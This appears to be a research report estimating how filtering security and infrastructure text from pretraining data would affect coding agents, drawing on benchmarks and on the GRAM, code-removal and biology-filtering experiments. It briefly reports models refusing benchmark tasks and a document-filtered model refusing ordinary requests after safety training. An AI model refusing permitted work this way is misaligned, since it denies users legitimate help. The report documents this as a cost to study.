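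*Benchmarks as Software* tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. Giving the agents more time closed the gap, so the models were able to do the tasks but had run out of time. A filtered model might fail for the same reason if it had to read the manual before every step. Running the benchmark with both short and long time limits would help separate tasks the model does slowly from tasks it cannot do at all.

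Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. According to the release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026), nine had depended on outside software that had since changed, and eight gave some valid solutions too little time or computing power. After the corrections, at least one agent could solve every task. The best models now solve about nine in ten, which limits how well version 2.1 can distinguish among them. It still distinguishes among weaker models, some of which score below 20% in tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluator.

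### FrontierBench and its successors

The Terminal-Bench team released a harder set of 74 tasks in July 2026 as FrontierBench v0.1, and soon renamed it Terminal-Bench 3.0. In August the team removed eight tasks and revised others to make version 4.0, which has 66 tasks and allows eight hours for each. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists the tasks' subjects as software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media.

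Harder tasks do not necessarily require more knowledge of infrastructure. Anthropic describes the 74-task version of Terminal-Bench as placing more emphasis on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. A model could struggle with most of these tasks for reasons unrelated to the filtering of its training data. Some tasks are still relevant to filtering, since the outputs that Terminal-Bench grades include database snapshots and images of whole virtual machines.

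The removals may have made Terminal-Bench slightly less sensitive to security filtering. According to the version 4.0 notes, two of the eight removed tasks were cut because models refused to do them. Refusals usually concern sensitive subjects, so a security filter might have affected those tasks too. Safety classifiers also interrupted some of Anthropic's runs on the earlier version, which can lower a model's score even if the model has lost no knowledge.

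The table gives recent high scores. The figure for the original SWE-Bench Pro comes from a comparison published in June by R&D World (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | High score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 96.0% | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 89.5% | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 731 | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World |
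| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 99.4% | Claude Opus 5 | Dan and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 91.4% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierBench v0.1 (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | 74 | 44.4% | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis |

These scores come from different harnesses and time limits, so small differences between them mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, with 64.8%. Developers are also moving to other tests. The results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes neither SWE-bench nor the general Terminal-Bench.

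### Setting up, deploying and repairing a service

A programmer who joins a project often has to get it running on a new machine first. SWE-bench doesn't test this step, and Terminal-Bench tests it only in some tasks. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) calls setup a fragile bottleneck for agents, because it takes a long chain of decisions and depends on outside tools. A small loss of reliability at each step could therefore matter more in setup than in a short code fix.

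EnvBench (2025) tests whether an agent can configure 329 Python projects and 665 projects in Java and related languages so that each one compiles or, for Python, passes an automatic check of the code. The best method succeeded on 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the others, but those results come from models that are now well out of date. The checks do not involve running the finished program. In SetupBench (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), agents start from a bare Linux system and have to install packages, prepare databases and start background services. SetupBench is probably the closest match to the setup work that a broad filter would affect.

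Testing whether a model can write deployment configuration requires a separate benchmark. IaC-Eval gives a model a description of cloud resources, such as servers and storage, and the model has to write the Terraform code that would create them. Filtering out Terraform files should directly affect this score. The result would show whether the model could still write Terraform, but not whether it could keep the resulting system running.

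ITBench, originally from IBM, tests whether an agent can diagnose a failing service. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the agent receives a saved record of an incident on a Kubernetes system, including alerts, events and request traces, and has to identify the components that caused it. One possible cause is a network policy, which controls which programs may communicate. A model trained on data with only the security content removed could therefore fail some cases, even though most people would call this infrastructure work. Because the agent works from a saved record, the test does not show whether it could repair the fault.

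Mercor's APEX-SWE tests building and connecting systems, as well as observability, which is working out what a program is doing from logs and similar records. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. These scores are high enough that a strong model could still show a clear loss if infrastructure and security content were removed from its training data.

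All of these tests mainly check whether the agent reached a working result or the right diagnosis, so they could miss insecure settings such as a service that runs as root. FrontierCode, a private benchmark from Cognition, also grades code quality, and its latest version judges it by whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on that version. A test in this style could penalise insecure settings if its grading criteria covered them.

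## Pretraining experiments that left out security text or code

Researchers have trained language models from scratch without academic security papers, without a particular programming language, or without any code files. Leaving out the security papers, along with other specialist text, had no measurable effect on how well a model predicted general text. Leaving out a programming language or all code files made the model much worse at whatever was left out. None of these experiments targeted Dockerfiles, permissions or logging, and none tested the models as coding agents, so they only loosely constrain estimates of the engineering cost.

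### The GRAM experiment

Roland and colleagues ran the experiment closest to testing a security filter while developing GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that confines knowledge of a sensitive subject to a removable part of a model. To test whether GRAM worked as well as pretraining filtering, they also trained models on filtered data. Those models are more relevant to this report than GRAM itself.

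The main models had 800 million parameters. Their general training data, which the researchers call the core, came to about 16 billion tokens: 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion from code in The Stack, and 160 million from general scientific papers. The researchers added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, from each of four specialist domains. Three of the domains were research papers on cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, an old family of programming languages. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the Lisp code as a proxy for specialised code with both harmful and legitimate uses.

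The experiment used a baseline model trained on all the data and five filtered models, each trained on the core data and at most one specialist domain. Four of the filtered models were trained without the cybersecurity papers, but they also lacked at least two other domains, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing those papers. The researchers labelled text by its source instead of using a classifier, so the results do not include any loss in performance from wrongly removed documents.

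GRAM replaces the five filtered training runs with one. It gives every layer of the model a small module of extra neurons for each specialist domain. The cybersecurity module always learns from cybersecurity text, but the shared part of the model learns from it only about half the time. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, which allows 16 combinations. The shared part always learns from general text, and during that training the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

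If GRAM worked in production, a company could give its infrastructure engineers a version of the model with the security module and give everyone else a version without it. The missing security content would then hinder fewer users' engineering work. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measured each model by its loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. Differences in loss are hard to compare across subjects because loss falls more and more slowly during training, at a rate that depends on the subject. The researchers therefore converted each loss into a compute ratio.

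They recorded the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the results:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each domain. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss. The compute ratio compares two such steps:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(filtered model's final loss) ÷ L⁻¹(baseline's final loss)

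A ratio of 1 means the filtered model predicts the domain as well as the fully trained baseline does. A ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

Suppose the baseline finishes with a loss of 2.50 on security text and the filtered model with 2.68. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, the compute ratio is (2.50 / 2.68)^10, or about 0.50, so a 7% rise in loss halves the ratio. With the same constants, a 0.1% rise in loss gives a ratio of 0.99. The ratio is therefore sensitive to small changes in loss, but a model with a ratio of 0.5 does not necessarily complete half as many tasks as the baseline.

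### What the filtered models lost

On core data, the filtered 800-million-parameter models had an average compute ratio of 0.992, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.047. Any general loss in performance was too small to detect with three training runs per configuration, but the interval includes a loss equivalent to about 5% of the baseline's training compute.

The filtered models averaged 0.530 on the domains they had not seen, but scores differed greatly between subjects. Roland and colleagues give scores for each domain only for GRAM and for a method that adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights each trained on one domain, to a filtered model. The table shows both methods with only virology kept.

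| Domain | GRAM | Filtered model with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Virology (kept) | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| Cybersecurity (removed) | 0.760 | 0.723 |
| Nuclear physics (removed) | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Lisp (removed) | 0.070 | 0.103 |

Plain filtering averaged 0.491 on the same three removed domains, between GRAM (0.494) and LoRA (0.476), so its cybersecurity score was probably close to theirs. A model that had never trained on the security papers could predict them about as well as the baseline could after three-quarters of its training.

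One reason is that a security paper consists largely of ordinary academic English. In a sample sentence about attacks, Roland and colleagues found that per-token loss rose mostly on words such as "attack" and "misclassify", and hardly at all on grammar. A similar effect appeared when they trained tiny models on children's stories. Leaving out stories about past eras gave a ratio of 0.899 on those stories, while leaving out stories about deadlines gave 0.637. Presumably the model could learn more of what it needed for past eras from the remaining stories.

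Average loss over all tokens can hide errors that matter in engineering. One wrong token can stop a Dockerfile from building or leave a private key readable by every user, yet barely change the file's average loss.

The results for Lisp were very different. The core data contained about 60 times as much code in other languages as the Lisp that was removed, but the models trained without Lisp predicted Lisp code only as well as the baseline had after 7% to 10% of its training. Marosi and Antal found a consistent result when they removed a similarly small amount of Rust. Dockerfiles and Terraform's configuration language also have their own syntax, so the effect of removing them would probably be closer to that of removing Lisp than to that of removing security papers.

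Filtering also seems to reduce performance on the specialist domains it keeps. The filtered models scored only 0.824 on the one specialist domain they trained on. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM does better here because training on each specialist domain improves performance on the others. But the training procedure may explain much of the gap. The baseline combined specialist and general text in each weight update, while the filtered models used one kind of text per update. An unfiltered model of 200 million parameters that also used one kind of text per update scored 0.95 on core text and only 0.76 on specialist text. At 5 billion parameters, where all the models used mixed updates, the filtered model scored 1.006 on the domain it kept.

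Turning on all four GRAM modules in the 800-million-parameter model restored the cybersecurity score to 0.949 but lowered the core score from 0.960 to 0.902. A programmer using the full version would have a model with security knowledge but slightly worse general prediction.

### Results at larger scale

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data with model size and kept the four specialist domains at a combined 1% of the core. For plain filtering, they trained only models that kept virology and dropped the other three domains.

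| Parameters | Core tokens | Core score | Removed domains | Removed domains after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.927 | 0.665 | 1.051 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.912 | 0.540 | 0.787 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.991 | 0.491 | 0.579 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.969 | 0.427 | 0.474 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.977 | 0.419 | 0.449 |

The harm to general performance did not grow with model size, but the filtered models fell further behind on the missing subjects. Lisp alone cannot explain the decline. Even if the Lisp score had dropped to zero at 5 billion parameters, cybersecurity and nuclear physics would have averaged at most 0.63, compared with about 0.69 at 800 million. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning language in general, which it can do from other text, while a larger model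 has already learned that, so more of its further progress depends on text about the subject.

If the same trend held for infrastructure text, filtering would put larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts on infrastructure work. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A company that moved to a larger filtered model could therefore get better Dockerfiles, though the improvement would be smaller than without the filter.

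The last column shows the scores after the researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. Larger models recovered less, partly because the amount of retraining text stayed fixed while the amount of text removed grew with model size. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the text removed from each domain for the 50-million-parameter model, but only 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. A developer who wanted to restore Docker skills after filtering would have no reason to use so little text.

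### Security and infrastructure material that stayed in

The cybersecurity set in the GRAM experiment consists of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems from an online research archive, which makes it a poor match for what programmers read. The sample sentence on attacks is about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying its input, which has little to do with protecting a server. Removing such papers would probably not affect whether a model knows how to run a container as a non-root user.

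Much more relevant material stayed in the core. Suryanto and colleagues' figures imply two possible shares of security text in the web crawl they classified, the lower being about 0.5%. If educational web pages contain that lower share, the core had about 67 million tokens of security text, more than the 40 million tokens of papers removed in the experiment. If the core's code had the same mix of files as the first two versions of The Stack, it also contained 11 to 21 million tokens of Dockerfiles, shell scripts and PowerShell.

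In another part of the research, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the data for a set of 400-million-parameter models, so filtering missed about half of the specialist text. The filtered model scored 0.851 on the specialist domains, compared with an average of 0.500 on the three removed domains after complete filtering at the same size. A security filter that missed half its target might therefore remove little security ability. It would probably also do little harm to software-engineering ability, but only because it had failed to remove much.

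The core score is also a weak test of programming. Code was about 15% of the core data, and the researchers do not report a separate score for mainstream languages. If the loss on code rose by 1%, the average loss over the core would rise by roughly 0.15%, which variation between training runs could easily hide. Anthropic notes that the evaluations measure next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. The models also had no post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether learning in a live command-line environment would restore the missing skills.

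### Removing all code

A more drastic experiment is to remove code files altogether. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models with and without standalone code, using a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They kept the number of training tokens fixed by replacing the code with more text from the other categories, such as web pages and mathematics. The table gives some results for their 5-billion-parameter models.

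| Benchmark | Subject | With code files | Without code files |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| MBPP | Basic Python programs | 42.7 | 20.1 |
| MultiPL-E | Several programming languages | 28.8 | 9.1 |
| BIRD-SQL | Database queries | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 52.0 | 53.8 |

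The model trained without code files scored about half as high on short Python functions as the model trained with them. It could still learn some programming because Zhao and colleagues kept a category of mixed code and prose, which included notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Similarly, a model could still learn a good deal about Docker if a filter removed Dockerfiles but kept Docker tutorials, but the broad filter would remove both.

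Scores fell by about 70% on MultiPL-E and BIRD-SQL and by about 50% on the two Python tests. Perhaps the remaining mixed text covered Python better than other languages. If so, a model's skill with less common formats such as Kubernetes manifests would depend more on training on the files themselves. At 1 billion parameters, the HumanEval score fell from 24.4 to 2.4, a much larger proportional loss than at 5 billion. The larger model evidently learned more from the remaining text, whereas in the GRAM experiment larger models fell further behind. The experiments use different measures and remove very different amounts of text, so it is unclear which pattern an infrastructure filter would follow.

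The gain on MATH500 illustrates how subjects compete for a fixed token budget, since removing one makes room for others. An experiment that replaces the removed text therefore measures the value of that text minus the value of its replacement. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, models trained with code scored 14.38% lower on average in mathematics than models trained without it. The effect was uneven, and removing code lowered the OlympiadBench score at 5 billion parameters.

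Any such benefit would be much smaller for a security filter. Removing code that makes up 20% of a corpus leaves room for every other subject to grow by 25%, but removing security text that makes up 1% leaves room for growth of only about 1%. The replacement would still matter a little, since extra application code would presumably help a coding model more than extra web pages.

Earlier work found that training on code also improves models' performance on other subjects. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) compared models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained with and without code. They found that, compared with training on text alone, adding code raised reasoning scores by up to 8.2% and world-knowledge scores by up to 4.2%, and multiplied programming performance by up to 12.

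Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the studies defined code. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup such as Markdown and HTML, which contains a lot of ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues counted only executable programs and kept mixed material in both versions of their corpus. Most infrastructure documentation is mixed material, so an experiment on the broad filter could give different results depending on whether its designers treat an installation guide as code or as text.

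Zhao and colleagues' data-cleaning rules limit what their experiment shows about infrastructure. They discarded any file that was less than 30% executable code (function bodies, control flow and expressions). Most configuration files would probably fail that test, so even the training data "with code" may have included few of them.

### Transfer between programming languages

The evidence that skill in one programming language transfers to others is mixed, and it comes from general-purpose languages rather than shell scripts or configuration files. If skill transferred fully, removing infrastructure formats would do little harm to a model's software-engineering ability, because the model could learn the same ideas from Python or Go.

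In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of languages drawn from Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. Each model trained on 128 billion tokens, either 64 billion tokens of one language seen twice or 64 billion tokens of that language plus 64 billion of another. They then measured the loss on the first language.

Most languages benefited from being paired with another language. Replacing the repeated Java with C#, which has a similar structure, lowered the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718. Python was the exception, as only one of its six possible partners, Java, lowered its loss, by 0.010, while the others raised it by between 0.007 and 0.021. This result mildly favors filtering, since it suggests that a model can predict Python well without much help from other languages. But the comparison is with a second pass over 64 billion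 tokens of Python, and the loss measures how well a model predicts Python files, not whether it can install and run a Python program.

*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) tested how well models transfer to programming languages missing from their pretraining data. The models predict numerical properties of programs and do not write code. The researchers divided about 437,000 pretraining examples among one, two, four or six languages. Adding languages without adding examples did not clearly improve results on unseen languages and sometimes made them worse. The researchers suggest that varied problems may help a model more than varied syntax. Infrastructure files add both kinds of variety. A Dockerfile, for example, has its own syntax and specifies what a program needs to run on another machine, a problem that ordinary functions rarely address.

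*Parallel-SFT* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to transfer skills from one programming language to another and also calls the results mixed. Older studies mostly found positive transfer, but many of them tested tasks such as code search that don't require the model to write anything. A more recent study found that models often did worse when given examples in another language than when given none.

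### Implications for each filter width

These results support the narrow filter most strongly. By the earlier estimates, it would remove 0.02% to 0.2% of a corpus, which is less than any one specialist domain in the GRAM experiment. Removing three or four such domains had no detectable effect on core text, so a narrow filter is unlikely to harm general prediction. The experiment does not show whether the model could still do the security tasks in Terminal-Bench, because it did not isolate attack techniques or test whether its models could carry out tasks.

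The GRAM experiment removed between 0.75% and 1% of its corpus, which is comparable to the estimated 0.4% to 1.3% that the middle filter would remove. This suggests that the loss of tokens alone would do negligible harm. The experiment is much weaker evidence about lost skills, because its models could still learn about permissions and firewalls from web pages and code. A more relevant experiment would remove those pages too, then check whether the model still sets `runAsNonRoot` when it writes a manifest.

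The broad filter would probably damage infrastructure skills much more than general programming. The Lisp and Rust results suggest that a model needs examples of a format to use it well, and the Python results suggest that application code depends less on other languages. HumanEval would be a poor test of this damage, because a model could write every function correctly and still be unable to start a web server. The damage to infrastructure work could be worse than in the experiments that removed all code files, because those models could still learn about deployment from web pages that a broad filter would remove.

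Removing configuration files might also affect how an agent issues commands. Many agents use tool calls, which are short structured messages that a harness turns into actions. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that code-heavy pretraining teaches small models this format, because JSON, YAML and similar text contain the same braces, quotation marks and short names. The paper proposes this explanation but does not test it by removing such text. The loss from removing configuration files alone would probably be small, because ordinary programs also contain many of these patterns and developers can teach the format directly in post-training.

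## What filtering biology out of training data cost

Researchers have tested pretraining filters mainly on biology and medicine. In five studies from 2025 and 2026, filters made models worse at the target subject but barely changed their average performance on everything else. Performance on neighbouring subjects sometimes fell much more than the average, especially when researchers widened the filter. These results suggest that a narrow security filter would do little harm to a model's other abilities. They are weaker evidence about infrastructure, because many programming tasks involve containers, permissions or logs, while few tasks outside biology require virology.

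### The filters and what they removed

The simplest filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly", which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. The filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining (500 billion tokens) and 9.36% from a final stage (50 billion tokens) that was richer in scientific papers. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtered models were trained twice on a small part of the remaining text, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

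O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on 868 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.0% right and four filtered models got between 34.0% and 36.8%, where guessing would get 25%. On a harder version of the test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models scored between 24.4% and 26.8%, about the level of chance.

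Anthropic's filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored each document with a small fine-tuned language model. They then pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered datasets with the same number of examples. Filtering lowered one model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%, eliminating a third of its advantage over guessing. They describe this model only as medium-sized and do not state how much text the filter removed.

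Rathi and Radford filtered out a far broader subject, all of medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical. On two medical exams, the 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored close to chance.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models, with 254 million parameters, on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 3.7% of which came from biology articles. They mainly studied SGTM (selective gradient masking), a method related to GRAM. During training, articles labelled as biology update only a small reserved set of the model's parameters, which the researchers set to zero afterwards. For comparison, they trained models on two filtered versions of Wikipedia, one without biology and one without biology, medicine, chemistry,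 and earth and environment.

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the database entries. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, or 4.8% of entries in total.

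Developers of biological models already filter training data this way. As Maiwald and colleagues recount, the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The effect of this exclusion is harder to measure because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison.

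### Effects on general ability

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* appeared to do about as well on general tests as the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four tests, and the filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. The model with the highest average owed nearly all of its gain to LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which it happened to score seven points higher than the unfiltered model.

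Results were less favourable on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. The unfiltered model scored 44.9%. The two models whose final training stage used only the word list scored 43.2%, while the two that used the classifier in that stage scored 44.8% and 43.9%. Four of the subjects, including virology, are in biology. If the word-list models had lost all 1.7 points in those four, their score in each would have fallen by about 24 points, which is more than the gap between the unfiltered model's average and guessing. Some of the loss must therefore have come from other subjects or from chance differences between training runs. A word list that discards many harmless scientific papers could plausibly cause small losses across several sciences.

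Of the five studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues measured code separately. At their chosen threshold, they found no significant drop in performance on code, prose, mathematics, MMLU, or chemistry and biology questions, although the mathematics results were noisy. For code, they measured how well the model predicted existing code, but did not have it write programs and test whether they ran.

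Several of the studies replaced the removed text or trained for the same number of steps on what was left, so their results include any gain from the extra training on other text. The same was true of the experiments that removed code. On Wikipedia, removing biology improved predictions of articles on culture, geography and history as much as a 10% increase in training compute would have, because those articles made up more of the model's training.

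### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The Wikipedia experiment gives the clearest measurement of knowledge lost in neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, the percentage of training compute that the unfiltered model could give up and still match the filtered model. A penalty of 7% equals a compute ratio of 0.93.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
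|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology | 95% | 7% | 10% gain |
| Remove biology and the three neighbours | 96% | 67% | 15% gain |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The model in the first row was trained on every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment, with extra training time on them, but it still predicted them worse than the unfiltered model did. Unrelated subjects gained 10% over the same training run, so removing the biology articles probably caused a loss of more than 7% in these three subjects, which the extra training partly offset.

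Widening the filter raised the penalty in neighbouring fields from 7% to 67%. Much of that increase is unsurprising, since the wider filter removed articles on those fields. But it weakened the model's biology only slightly further. With the narrower filter, the model was already no better at biology than an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute, and the wider filter reduced that figure to 4%. A developer would have to value that small reduction very highly to accept the damage to medicine and chemistry.

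Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology after removing medicine from the training data, but that loss depended partly on where they drew the line between the two. Their definition of medicine included virology, immunology, neurology and human physiology, which many people would call biology, but excluded psychology and public health. A security filter would need similar decisions about encryption libraries, login pages and network settings, and each decision would shift some of the loss between security and related areas of software engineering.

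Chemistry and biology were also the first harmless subjects in which scores fell when Chen and colleagues made their weapons filter more aggressive. A developer who checked only average scores while lowering the threshold could miss the drop.

Removing viral proteins from the training data of protein models did little harm to their performance on other proteins. The models' loss (their prediction error, measured in nats) on 3,000 non-viral sequences changed by at most 0.008 nats at any model size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the agreement between predicted and measured effects of mutations, where 1 is perfect, fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and did not change for non-viral ones. Predictions of which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch each other improved by 0.6 percentage points. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the data for a 650-million-parameter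 model, the model still performed about as well on the viral families they kept.

The two experiments probably had different results because the subjects in one overlap more than those in the other. Medical articles use ideas that biology articles explain, but a model apparently learns little about most other proteins from viral ones. Security seems to depend on infrastructure much as medicine depends on biology, since a firewall rule makes sense only to someone who understands ports.

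The table sets the main results side by side. For *Deep Ignorance*, it shows the model that used the word list throughout.

| Study | Parameters | Removed | Target subject | Neighbouring subjects | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of documents | Score fell from 43.0% to 35.4% | Minor effect reported for school and college biology | MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2% |
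| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Not stated | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant loss in chemistry and biology | No significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | 1.8 billion | 18% of documents | Equal to 1/30 of the compute | Slight loss in biology | No visible loss |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology only | 254 million | 3.7% of tokens | Equal to 5% of the compute | 7% compute penalty | Equal to 10% more compute |
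| Maiwald and colleagues, widest filter | 650 million | 4.8% of entries | Loss rose by 0.161 nats | Little effect on viral families kept in the data | Loss changed by at most 0.006 nats |

The result for viral families in the last row comes from the narrower filters, because the widest one kept no viruses.

### How precision and recall set the cost

A filter with low recall misses some of the text it targets, which leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Low precision means the filter removes useful text, so precision determines much of the loss in software-engineering ability.

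O'Brien and colleagues deliberately favoured recall over precision. On a labelled test set, their word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Precision was probably much lower on ordinary web pages. When they had the classifier recheck the flagged documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5, the share of documents removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents flagged by the word list were harmless.

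The filter's mistakes included removing news about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programming question about how to stop people from reverse-engineering a C# application. The classifier had confirmed the removal of the programming question, even though its training data included cybersecurity documents labelled as harmless. In this version of the filter, a score of just over 1% was enough to discard a page. Most of its removals from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, were probably mistakes.

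A biology filter can therefore damage programming data by accident, and a security filter would do so much more often because its vocabulary overlaps with ordinary code. *Deep Ignorance* kept a term on its list only if at least 40% of the term's occurrences in a collection of biology papers were in hazardous papers. `kubectl`, the command that controls Kubernetes, would easily pass a similar test for infrastructure, but "port", "image" and "secret" would fail because they have many other uses in programs.

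A classifier that scores well on a test set can still make a poor filter. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, a large model with written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned one. But when they used the large model to double-check the small one's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the weapons score instead of lowering it. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A classifier that recognises textbook passages about firewalls could similarly fail on a half-commented configuration file.

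Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold. They found that this harmed larger models less, because larger models could learn harmless subjects from less text, but more aggressive filters still made the models worse at everything.

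### Removing tokens instead of documents

Token-level filtering does less damage than document-level filtering because most documents mix medical and other text. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. Only half of the tokens in the documents that their classifier marked as medical were medical, so removing those documents discarded about as many harmless tokens as medical ones. It also left all the medical sentences scattered through other pages. A token filter can keep the harmless half and remove the scattered sentences.

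The comparison used 521-million-parameter models trained with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of performance on medical text, token filtering reduced performance on biology text less than document filtering did. This advantage was greatest in the 1.8-billion-parameter models. At that size, a model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, and token filtering with placeholders lowered that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth.

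The researchers mostly automated the labelling of individual tokens, which makes it more practical for a large corpus. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and marked a token as medical when at least two medical features responded strongly to it. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse. A developer could therefore start from labelled files instead of marking every line of YAML.

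For software, how much token-level filtering would preserve depends on the file. It would keep most of a web application with a few logging calls, but almost every token in a Dockerfile is infrastructure content, so a broad filter would remove nearly all of it whether it filtered tokens or whole files. Token-level filtering could therefore prevent much of the accidental damage to application code but very little of the damage to deployment skills.

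Document filtering also caused an unexpected problem later in training. After the researchers taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests, the model trained on the document-filtered corpus refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models learned the distinction at least as well as the unfiltered model, perhaps because they could easily distinguish words they had trained on from words they had not. If the same happened in security, a document-filtered coding model might refuse harmless requests after safety training, a practical problem that pretraining loss does not measure.

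### What carries over to software

The same experimental method would work for security and infrastructure content with few changes. A developer could train pairs of models on equal amounts of text, try several thresholds, and test neighbouring subjects separately from general ones. Security and infrastructure would each need their own score, since removing one may harm the other.

A coding model trained without infrastructure text would probably also fall further behind an unfiltered one as both grew. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, unfiltered protein models improved by 0.196 on viral mutations, while filtered ones improved by only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, both improved by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford found the same widening gap for medicine, and the GRAM experiment showed a similar trend. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse in very large models if those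 models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

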